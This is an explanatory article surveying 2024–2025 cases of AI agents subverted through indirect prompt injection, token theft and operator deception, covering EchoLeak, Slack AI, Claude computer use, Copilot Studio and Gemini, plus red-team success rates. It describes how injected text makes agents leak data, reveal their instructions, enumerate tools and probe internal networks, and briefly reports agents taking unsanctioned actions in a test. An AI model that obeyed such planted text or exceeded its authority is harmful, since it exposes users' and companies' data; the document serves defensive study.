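# AI agents turned to reconnaissance and identity misuse: the documented cases of 2024 and 2025

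## What it means to subvert an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write text. A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a browser, a command line or a customer database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public code repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. To subvert an agent is to make it, or the access it holds, serve a purpose that its owner or developer did not authorise. This includes both misleading an agent with an email and stealing its access keys without interacting with the model. During 2024 and 2025, researchers, security companies and AI developers published cases in which an attacker got an agent to survey a system, use someone else's access, or carry out some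 other step of an attack.

Reconnaissance means gathering information about people, systems, files or permissions in order to attack them. A burglar who phones an office to find out when the caretaker is on holiday is doing reconnaissance, even though the receptionist tells him nothing secret. Identity misuse means using an account, token or permission for a purpose its owner did not authorise. A neighbour who was given a key to feed the cat and uses it to read the bank statements is misusing it in this sense, although the lock is working normally.

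*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that reconnaissance with a hijacked agent, if it happens at all, comes after the attacker's text has got in, rather than first as in an ordinary break-in. The text can direct the model to list the files, tools and accounts within reach, and the next step depends on what it finds.

### The loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox. The program around the model combines her request with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a prompt, which is the whole text the model will receive. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool, such as a mailbox search.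 The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the surrounding program makes the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model, which again produces an answer or another call. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer, which may take hundreds of calls.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the agent has read stays in the prompt for later steps, at least until the program condenses a long history to save room. An email the agent opened at step three can still affect what it does at step thirty.

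Instructions and data reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Codex labels the parts of a prompt. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it, and the results of tool calls have their own label. But these labels are part of the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the order of priority.

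In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an old weakness of websites. A visitor could type a database command into a form, and the database would run it. Developers fixed this by passing the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database engine can never treat the entry as a command. They can't separate instructions from data this way in a language model, because it processes all text by predicting what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his own CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that line even though it is clearly part of the data.

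Such a line is a prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It is called an indirect prompt injection when it sits in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, and Surapani and colleagues accept that this training lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions. But the training does not prevent every such action, and according to Brodt and colleagues, a single poisoned page can reach every user whose agent retrieves it.

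### Where an agent gets its authority

Access rights on a computer belong to accounts, not models, and an agent gets them in three main ways.

An agent working in a browser session where the user is already logged in can do anything the user can do there. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, calls it nearly impossible to distinguish such an agent's actions from the user's. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop can similarly act as the programmer, except where the agent's developer has restricted it. Codex restricts only its built-in command tool, and tools from other suppliers have to provide their own safeguards.

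An AI agent may hold an access token, a digital key that lets a program act on an account without a password. The user approves the connection once, on a consent screen, and the service issues a token that the agent presents with each later request, even when the user is away. Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them.

An agent may instead run under a service account, which an organisation creates for a program rather than a person. A company assistant that answers questions for the whole staff may have one, and it then tends to have broader permissions than most of its users.

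An agent's identity consists of the account, tokens and permissions under which it acts. Services check this identity competently, but authentication only establishes who is calling. Authorisation decides whether the caller may take a particular action. Surapani and colleagues stress that a valid token shows that a request came from a known agent, but not whether the user's task called for it. The logs may be of little help afterwards because, according to South, services often record an agent's action exactly as if the user had taken it. He proposes a token that names both the person who delegated the authority and the agent that exercised it.

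The standard advice is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. This is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance which steps the model will choose. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, were still asking the public how to apply least privilege to agents.

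### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for much of this, the "confused deputy", before language models existed. In 1988, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told what he called "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write anywhere in the system directory so that it could keep statistics in a file there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the place for his notes, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

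Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler acted for two parties, held authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority it was using. The compiler's code contained no errors. Tymshare first added a way for a program to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer who wants notes written to a file must then give the compiler a capability for that file. If he has no capability for the billing records, he cannot get the compiler to write there on his behalf.

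Agents fall into the same pattern easily. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise invoices. The agent opens a message containing a stranger's request for payment and passes the request to a finance agent, without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent presents a valid credential, and the payment service pays. The service has identified its caller correctly, but it has no way to detect that the request came from the message.

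The comparison is imperfect. Surapani and colleagues list three differences. First, a model's choice depends on the wording of the prompt and on chance, while a compiler does the same thing every time. Second, the authority is spread over users, operators, several agents and the services they call. Third, the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, while Hardy's customer had to make an explicit request to the program. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds a fourth difference, which is that the doubt with an agent is about what the master meant rather than which master the deputy serves.

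This last difference makes Hardy's solution less effective for agents. A programmer can specify once that a program writes debugging notes with the customer's capability and statistics with the company's. An agent's model makes that choice again at each step, after reading the hostile text, and the unwanted payment may need no authority beyond what the user has already granted. Capabilities still help if they are narrow, since an agent that can only read invoices cannot pay anyone. But Surapani and colleagues found no framework that enforces capabilities all the way from the user to the tool, and a capability for "email" is too broad to help much. David C concludes that the classic confused deputy can be fixed, while a language model is "inherently confusable" and leaves a risk that designers can only reduce. He bases this on how present models work and presents it as likely, and nobody has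 proved that a better separation of instructions from data is impossible.

Writers also differ over how broadly to apply the term "confused deputy". *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for agents that use their own higher permissions on behalf of a user who lacks them, as when a company assistant gives everyone's salary to an employee who has no access to the personnel database. The invoice case would not count under this definition if the user was entitled to make the payment herself. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to any authorised agent manipulated into an unintended use, whoever the user is. This broader definition is more useful when the user is the victim.

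### Four ways to turn an agent

In the published cases, attackers reached the agent, or its access, by four routes. A protection that closes one route can be useless against another.

One way to subvert an agent is to plant hostile text where the agent will read it, which requires no account or foothold. Nobody can yet make a model reliably ignore such text, so the sounder protections limit what the agent can do after reading it. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from an outside party, it should have no more privileges than that party has.

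Malware can also start an agent already installed on the victim's machine, as it did in the Nx compromise of 2025. This attack resembles a Trojan horse, a program that abuses the authority its user gives it by running it. Hardy called the Trojan horse the companion problem to the confused deputy. The malware already has the user's rights, so the agent adds skill at searching but no new access. Screening emails and web pages for injected instructions does not stop this attack. The victim needs protection against tampered software and an agent that other programs cannot start without a person's approval.

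The attacker may instead be the agent's operator, who lies to it about the purpose of the work. GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used this method. Such lies are a form of jailbreaking, which means persuading a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop this, because the lie comes from the person whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The victims have no control over the agent and must defend their networks as they would against any intruder. Only the developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious use and close the account.

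Finally, a thief can take the agent's tokens and use them directly, as in the Salesloft Drift theft of 2025. No one deceives the model, which may not even be running, so *Delegation Without Trust* lists token theft as a separate threat from the confused deputy. Making the model immune to every injection would not have prevented the theft. The damage depends on how soon the token expires, how much it gives access to, whether it works for anyone other than the client that received it, and how fast the owner can cancel it. South regards cancellation as largely unsolved where one agent has passed its authority on to others.

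Agents that attack without an attacker directing them are a separate matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the institute's July 2026 test, in which agents working on a security exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found no resulting harm.

### Grades of evidence

How much a case proves depends on where it happened. In a laboratory test, researchers build the agent's surroundings themselves, with invented accounts and data. They can repeat an attack many times and report how often it works, but the test includes none of a real organisation's defences. In a demonstration on a live product, researchers attack a service that customers use, normally through their own accounts. This shows that the vendor's safeguards failed at that time, but not whether a criminal ever tried the same thing. In an incident,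 a real attacker acted against people or organisations that had not agreed to it. Incidents are the best evidence of what attackers find worth doing, but they are often the least well documented, since the logs may not separate the agent's actions from the user's and the fullest account may come from a company with a reputation to protect. Evidence that an attack was attempted also doesn't confirm that it caused harm.

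Surveys tend to group the grades together. Brodt and colleagues place thirty-six "studies and incidents" in one table and score each by the number of attack stages it went through, which measures how elaborate an attack was but is little guide to whether it harmed anyone. (The number that reached four or more stages is given as twenty-one in the abstract and fifteen in the introduction.) Most of the entries are researchers' demonstrations. In one entry, from November 2024, a player persuaded Freysa, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000, which Brodt and colleagues call the first real-world financial impact. But Freysa was a public contest whose organisers had invited people to try this, so it had no unwilling victim. The table leaves out the Nx compromise, GTG-1002 and the Salesloft Drift theft, none of which began with text planted for a victim's agent to read.

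## How text an agent reads can take control of it

An indirect prompt injection attack takes up to five steps. The attacker plants instructions in text, the agent reads the text, the model follows the instructions, a tool carries out the action and, if the aim is theft, the data is sent to the attacker. The attack fails if any step fails. The best-known cases differ mostly in the final step and in how much the victim had to do for the attack to work.

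### From planted text to stolen data

The attacker first puts text somewhere that strangers can write to and the agent will later read. An inbox is the obvious choice because anyone who knows the address can send mail to it, but web pages, shared documents, public chat channels and even system logs also work. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, describes the planted item as looking like the ordinary data an agent works with. The item's formatting may hide the crucial lines from a human reader but leave them in the text the model receives.

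Sometimes the user sends the agent to the planted item, for example by asking it to summarize a web page. Office assistants more often find the item by searching. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks through the user's mail and files for passages relevant to her question and adds them to the prompt. The model then uses those passages to write an answer. The user doesn't choose the passages, and she may never have opened the email that one of them came from.

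Instructions and data reach the model in one sequence, so an attacker can forge signs of authority. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which entrants succeeded with text that imitated new rules from the developer, the model's own earlier reasoning, or a notice that a new session had begun. The same injection may work one time and fail the next, so testers can measure its success rate.

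If the model follows the text, its tool calls go through like any others, under the agent's identity. An attacker who wants to steal data still needs a way to get it out. The agent could email it, but the more common method in the published cases is to put the data in a web address. When a computer requests a page, the server receives the whole address and usually records it, so anyone who runs that server can read a password that the agent has written into the address. Some products send the request only when the user clicks a link, while others send it automatically when displaying the answer or let the agent visit the page itself. An attacker who wants to delete files or trigger a payment doesn't need to get any data out.

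### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 the company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that a stranger could use Copilot to steal that material. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and published it in June. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The attacker had to send one email to an employee and needed no account at the company. The employee did not have to open the message or click anything, which is why security researchers call the attack "zero-click". Once the email was in the mailbox, Copilot could retrieve it while collecting material for an answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four components: the email, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, the model's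 tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a path for outgoing requests. In Aim's controlled test, Copilot fetched data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in a request the attacker could observe.

Microsoft had prepared for attacks of this kind. It screened incoming content with a classifier, a separate program that tries to recognise injected instructions, and it removed outside links from Copilot's answers. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack chained several bypasses to get past both defences. Copilot's access to company content worked as Microsoft intended. Copilot needed to read the employee's documents to be useful to her, and that access also gave it something to leak.

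Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3, or critical, on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, one grade lower. Both ratings are based on an attacker needing no privileges and no help from the user. They measure how bad an attack could be, not whether one took place.

Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so customers did not have to install a fix. Microsoft repaired the flaw in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, according to Information Security Buzz. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but it is also best placed to search the servers' logs, and no customer has publicly reported a loss. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" zero-click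 exploit of its type. That is fair if "real-world" refers to the product, which many companies were using. But Aim's researchers carried out the only known attack, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration on a live product.

The basic idea was not new either. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same assistant, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The injection again arrived in an email, and Copilot searched the inbox and put what it found into a link, partly in characters that the user could not see. The victim had to click the link before any data left the company. Six months after Microsoft fixed that flaw, Aim reported a version that needed no click. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, called it an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Each repair had blocked a particular way of sending data out,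 but the model could still be made to follow instructions in an email.

### Slack AI and Claude's computer use

Slack is a workplace chat service with public channels, open to everyone in an organisation's workspace, and private channels, open only to invited members. Its assistant, Slack AI, answers questions by searching messages. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that someone outside a private channel could use the assistant to get information posted there.

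PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* supposes that an employee keeps an API key, a sort of password for programs, in a private channel. The attacker can't see that channel but can post in a public one. Slack AI searches all public channels, including those the employee hasn't joined. When she later asks the assistant about her key, the search returns both the key and the attacker's message. The model follows the instructions in the message and offers her a link. Clicking it sends the key to the attacker's server as part of the web address, as Willison (2024) explains in a commentary with the same title.

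This attack required more of both the attacker and the victim than EchoLeak did. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace, and the victim had to ask a suitable question and then click. The need for an account was already weakening, because from 14 August Slack AI also read uploaded documents and Google Drive files, which often come from outside the organisation. PromptArmor warned that this increased the exposure.

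Slack said that searching public channels the user had not joined was intended behaviour, according to Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection*. That design is reasonable on its own, since any member of the workspace may read those channels anyway. The danger came from putting a stranger's message and a private key into one prompt. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reported that Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published.

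The third case involved malware rather than document theft. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, a feature that lets its model Claude operate a whole computer by looking at screenshots to decide what to do and running commands. Within days, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used a web page to make Claude infect the machine it was operating. He describes the experiment in *ZombAIs*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

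Rehberger's page contained a request to download a program and start it. Claude visited the page and did as the text asked. Willison (2024) notes in *ZombAIs* that Claude even worked out for itself an extra step that the computer required before the file would run. The program then connected the machine to a server that Rehberger controlled, of the kind criminals use to send orders to infected computers. Rehberger did not need to disguise the request or evade a filter. But he supplied the page, the program and the server himself, and he was testing a product that its maker had labelled unfinished.

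He also wrote that Anthropic had been open about the risk. Before the demonstration, the company had advised running the feature on a separate virtual machine, keeping sensitive data away from it, limiting the websites it could reach and having a person oversee sensitive steps (quoted in Willison, 2024). It had also trained the model on injection attacks, but evidently did not expect the training to be enough. Anthropic left much of the protection to whoever set up the machine, whereas Microsoft and Slack repaired their services centrally.

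### The three preconditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send data out. An attacker can use an agent that has all three to steal the user's data. Each capability is useful and harmless enough by itself, and a user may connect one more tool to an assistant without noticing that it now has all three.

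EchoLeak fits the pattern completely. Copilot could read company documents, a stranger's email supplied the untrusted content, and the outgoing request carried the data away. Slack AI also fits, but the data left only if the victim clicked a link. A yes-or-no test does not capture this difference. A person who has to click may notice that the link looks odd, but EchoLeak needed no click, so nobody at the victim's company had that chance.

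Slack AI also shows how broadly one has to read the third condition, the ability to communicate with the outside. The assistant had no tool for sending messages to strangers, so a designer reading its list of functions might have concluded that it didn't meet this condition, but being able to display a link was enough. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer turning addresses into clickable links. This removed only the third condition, which is often the least disruptive repair because the assistant can still read everything it needs.

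The computer-use demonstration fits less well. Claude read untrusted content and had an internet connection, but the attack gave Rehberger control of the computer and would have worked even if the machine held no private data. Anthropic's advice to keep sensitive data away from Claude would have limited what he could take, but it would not have prevented the infection.

Willison's test covers only data theft, so an agent can pass it and still be dangerous. For example, it might pay a stranger's invoice, which reveals no secret, or delete files, which requires no connection to the attacker. For theft, the three conditions are close to necessary but not sufficient, since the model may ignore the planted text. They are useful because an organisation can check them by looking at what an agent is connected to, without estimating how often the model will be fooled.

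### Measured success rates up to 2025

A NIST post from January 2025 reports tests of how often an AI agent follows malicious instructions in the data it reads. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the tests using AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: office work, travel, Slack and banking. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and, while working on it, reads data that contains an attacker's task. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. The institute tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earlier AgentDojo results had placed among the most resistant models.

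The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, then wrote new attacks for this model with help from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed the attacks on a random part of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks they had used to develop it. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which they had not been designed for. The original 11% therefore reflected the age of the attacks as much as the strength of the model, and the same may be true of any low figure from a fixed set of attacks.

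The institute also tested how repeating an attack affected its success. It chose five attacker's tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. Results varied widely between tasks. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script, essentially what Rehberger had shown, but the mass theft of files succeeded much less often.

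*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a far larger exercise, a public competition that the company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated situations, without knowing the models' names. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these got an agent to break its rules. Automated judges scored the entries first, and human experts heard appeals. Some entrants attacked directly, by typing into a chat as users, and others attacked indirectly, through data that the agent read.

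| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and almost nine times as often at making an agent take a forbidden action. Entrants chose their own methods and targets, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The result may be surprising, because developers want a model to obey its user and to treat an email only as information.

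The percentages in the table are successes divided by user sessions. An entrant could make many attempts, and dividing the 62,000 successes by all 1.8 million attempts gives only about 3.4%. Comparing success rates from different tests therefore requires first checking what the successes were divided by.

After the competition, the organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. One query per target produced violations for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten queries most models came close to 100%. These attacks had all worked before, so the results apply to an attacker who already has a good collection of attacks, not to a beginner. Larger and more capable models were not consistently more robust. GPT-4.5, for instance, was much bigger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

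### Results from 2026

These figures are out of date, since developers have replaced the models several times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition devoted entirely to indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models that were calling tools, writing code or operating computers. They had to make the agent do harm without the user noticing, and they succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2% of attempts). Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%).

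This 3.2% isn't directly comparable with the previous year's 27.1%, which counts sessions rather than attempts. Counted by attempts, the 2025 figure is 3.4%, but it includes direct attacks and was scored differently, so comparing the two contests doesn't show how much models improved. The wide spread between models is better evidence than the change between years, because the models faced the same contest. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that entrants found at least one successful attack against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, but seldom the other way round.

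The newest results come from system cards, the reports developers publish about their pre-release tests of a model. The most detailed figures are for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the same model operated a graphical desktop with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Opus 4.6's resistance to injection thus depends heavily on what it is doing.

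Later system cards point to further improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection. Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, but the company also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some kinds of malicious instructions. These results only rank the models, so even the lowest attack rate to date may be well above zero. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair of models on 9 November, so even the September results describe the previous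 generation.

In February, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only developer publishing numbers of this kind, so much of what the public knows about prompt injection in 2026 comes from one company's reports on its own models.

### Low rates and many attempts

At a success rate of 0.5%, a single email is unlikely to work, but an attacker can send many. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All of *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts, passes 50% at the 139th, and reaches 92% after 500.

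The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and the measurements show that this assumption fails. At 17.8% per attempt, it predicts an 86% success rate after ten attempts on the Opus 4.6 desktop agent and near certainty long before the 200th, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. For the US institute's tests, it predicts near certainty after 25 attempts, but the testers found 80%. This is probably because the average mixes easy targets with hard ones. Repeating an attack soon succeeds if the model gives way half the time, but doesn't help if the model refuses every time. The formula therefore overstates what an attacker gains by repeating the same attack against a single target.

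The formula can also understate the danger, because real attackers can change the text after each failure instead of repeating the same attack. The jump from 11% to 81% gives some idea of what tailoring can achieve. But the formula also ignores that a defender who notices a run of failed attempts can block the sender, which reduces the danger.

An attacker who doesn't care which victim he gets can send one email to each of many people instead of repeatedly targeting one. If each email has a 0.5% chance of success, sending 10,000 emails to 10,000 users of the same assistant will compromise 50 of them on average. This average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but if the users' agents share a weakness, the successes may be clustered, with none on one day and hundreds on another. The 0.5% is the average success rate of all contest entries, good and bad, against one model, so the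 50 is an illustration, not a forecast for any real assistant.

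## Agents made to gather information for an attacker

The researchers who attacked Copilot and Slack AI knew what they were looking for because they had set up the tests themselves, but an attacker who gets into a real company usually has to find out who approves payments, where the company keeps its contracts and which accounts can change what. Reading through folders to learn this is slow. An attacker who gains control of an office assistant can do it faster, because the assistant can already search the company's mail, files, calendars and chats, and can summarise the results.

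An attacker can learn three kinds of things through an agent. Facts about people and documents help him decide whom to deceive and what is worth stealing. Facts about systems and permissions, such as which servers the internet can reach, help him decide where to go next. Facts about the agent itself, including its tools, its instructions and any other agents it works with, help him work out what he could get it to do.

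### People and documents

In August 2024 Michael Bargury gave a talk on Microsoft 365 Copilot at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect, co-founded Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists six demonstrations from the talk. In three, the attacker has already taken over an employee's account and uses her Copilot as she would. In the other three, the attacker is an outsider who sends hostile text into the company.

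Bargury released a program that uses the stolen account to question Copilot automatically and collect the answers. According to Zenity's *Copilot Hunter*, it gathers the user's name, job title and manager, her weekly schedule, the people she works with, and the shared sites and documents she can open. It also looks for password-reset emails, which may lead to further accounts. A companion program goes through the victim's collaborators one at a time, finds her latest exchange with each and has Copilot draft a reply in her style. Spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient, normally takes some effort because the sender has to research each target first.

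In the slides for his talk *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury (2024) tallied his successes and failures. By the middle of the slides, he had listed two successes, profiling the user and bypassing the company's data loss controls from a compromised account, and two failures, getting in from outside and getting data out. He later added automated spear phishing to the successes.

The data loss controls depend partly on labels such as "confidential" that companies attach to documents. Copilot's answers are supposed to inherit the labels of the documents they draw on, so that other software can block or record their use. Bargury's slides show the labels disappearing. According to the slides, many documents also have no label, and Teams chat messages never have one. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, reports that Copilot relayed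 information the user had no permission to view. In his own list of demonstrations, Bargury claims only that he got round the labelling and data loss systems. That is a smaller claim, because a user who is allowed to open a document gains no new access when Copilot quotes it without a label.

The rest of the talk was about attacks by outsiders, and here Bargury partly overcame both of his earlier failures. An email from outside could control what Copilot searched for and what it answered. In one test, Copilot searched a company's files for its quarterly earnings and passed back a yes or no on whether they had exceeded a certain figure. Even that answer could be valuable before an earnings announcement.

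According to Lazzaro, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response told *Wired* that the company appreciated Bargury's work and was working with him on the problems. Bargury also credited Microsoft's defenses, telling Schwartz (2024) in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* that he had found ten separate security mechanisms in Copilot, which checked what went in, what came out and many steps between. But most such checks are of little use against someone using a stolen account. Asking who the victim works with most closely is a normal use of Copilot, and the account is authorized to receive the answer.

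### Systems and permissions

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist helps people run systems on Google's cloud, partly by explaining logs, the records that software keeps of the requests it receives. In September 2025 the security company Tenable disclosed that an outsider could use those logs to reach the assistant. Tenable's *The Trifecta* groups this flaw with two others in Google's Gemini products, all of which Google had fixed by then.

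The attacker needed no account. According to SecurityWeek, he sent the target organisation a specially written request, and the organisation's software copied his text into a log. The text did nothing until an employee asked Cloud Assist to explain the log. Cloud Assist then read the raw entry, including the attacker's text. iHLS's *Researchers Reveal Three Hidden Vulnerabilities in Gemini* explains that this text could make Cloud Assist run queries the employee had not asked for, such as a search for publicly reachable assets. SC Media's *Trio of Google Gemini vulnerabilities uncovered* adds queries about sensitive assets and the creation of phishing links.

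Logging hostile requests is normal and useful, since investigators need to see what an attacker sent. It became a weakness only when Google used a language model to read the logs. An outsider can find exposed servers by scanning the internet, so the more valuable queries are about settings that only the owner can see. The attacker would still need a way to receive the answers. Hackread's *Google Patches "Gemini Trifecta" Vulnerabilities in Gemini AI Suite* reports that Google stopped Cloud Assist from displaying malicious links, rolled back vulnerable models and added several layers of protection against injection. Blocking the links closes one route for sending data to the attacker, much as Amazon's fix to its business assistant did.

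In May 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached an internal network by a simpler method. It had built an investment adviser from three agents. One talked to the customer and assigned the work, another collected financial news, and the third managed share portfolios. All the customer data was invented. The attacker acted as an ordinary customer, typing requests.

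The news agent had a tool for reading web pages, with no restriction on which addresses it could visit. A customer could therefore give the agent the address of a private server on the adviser's network, and it would fetch the page as if it were a news article. Unit 42 notes that an attacker could use the same tool to map what else was on that network. Web developers have known this weakness for years as "server-side request forgery". Checking each address before the tool visits it works whether or not an attacker has fooled the model.

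Unit 42 attacked its own application, so no vendor had anything to repair. It built the adviser twice, once with the development kit CrewAI and once with AutoGen, and most of its nine attacks worked on both versions. Unit 42 stresses that neither kit is inherently vulnerable and blames careless design, misconfigured or unsafe tools, and models' difficulty resisting injection. The tests show what an attacker can do to an application with those faults, but not how many real applications have them.

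### The agent itself

Unit 42's first three attacks all sought to find out how the adviser was built. The customer got the front agent to reveal which other agents existed and what each did, information it needed to decide where to send each request. He had no direct contact with the other two agents, so he had the front agent pass questions on to them. He obtained each agent's instructions and a description of its tools, including what input each tool accepted.

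Bargury had done something similar with Copilot in 2024. His slides reproduce a long set of instructions obtained from the assistant, including one to refuse to discuss them, and describe its tool for searching company data. Such a leak can help an attacker when an agent acts on text from strangers, because the attacker learns which tools to ask it to use. Many developers would say, however, that a sound system should withstand an outsider knowing how it works.

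Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in two parts in 2025, describes an attack from the leak to the theft. Microsoft had promoted Copilot Studio, which lets companies build their own agents without writing code, with a video of a customer service agent made by the consulting firm McKinsey. The agent read incoming requests, looked up the customer's history and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant. Zenity built a simplified copy with invented customers and connected it to Salesforce, a widely used service for customer records.

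The attacker in this test needed only the address of the customer service inbox, which a company has to give out. The first email got the agent to reply with the name of the file it used to match customers to staff. A second email got it to list the tools Zenity had connected, as well as an internal Microsoft tool that agents use to search their files. Zenity's researchers had built the agent, so they could check its answers about their own files and tools, and those answers were accurate.

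In the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the researchers used those names in emails to the agent. When they asked for the contents of the file by name, the agent sent back all of it, about ten rows. When they told the agent how to use its Salesforce tool, it returned dozens of customer records, as many as fitted in one message. Nobody at the imaginary company clicked or approved anything. The names clearly made the later emails more precise, but Zenity never tried the theft without them, so the test does not show whether they were necessary.

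Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. Based on its own tests, Zenity thinks the fix was mainly an injection classifier, and it warns that differently worded emails could still get through. Zenity sells products for this problem, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an "instinctive" suspicion of such reports, but takes this one seriously because Microsoft did. Zenity's statement that this was "no theoretical exercise" is fair for the Microsoft product. However, Zenity attacked a copy of McKinsey's agent, and the real agent's safeguards may have been different.

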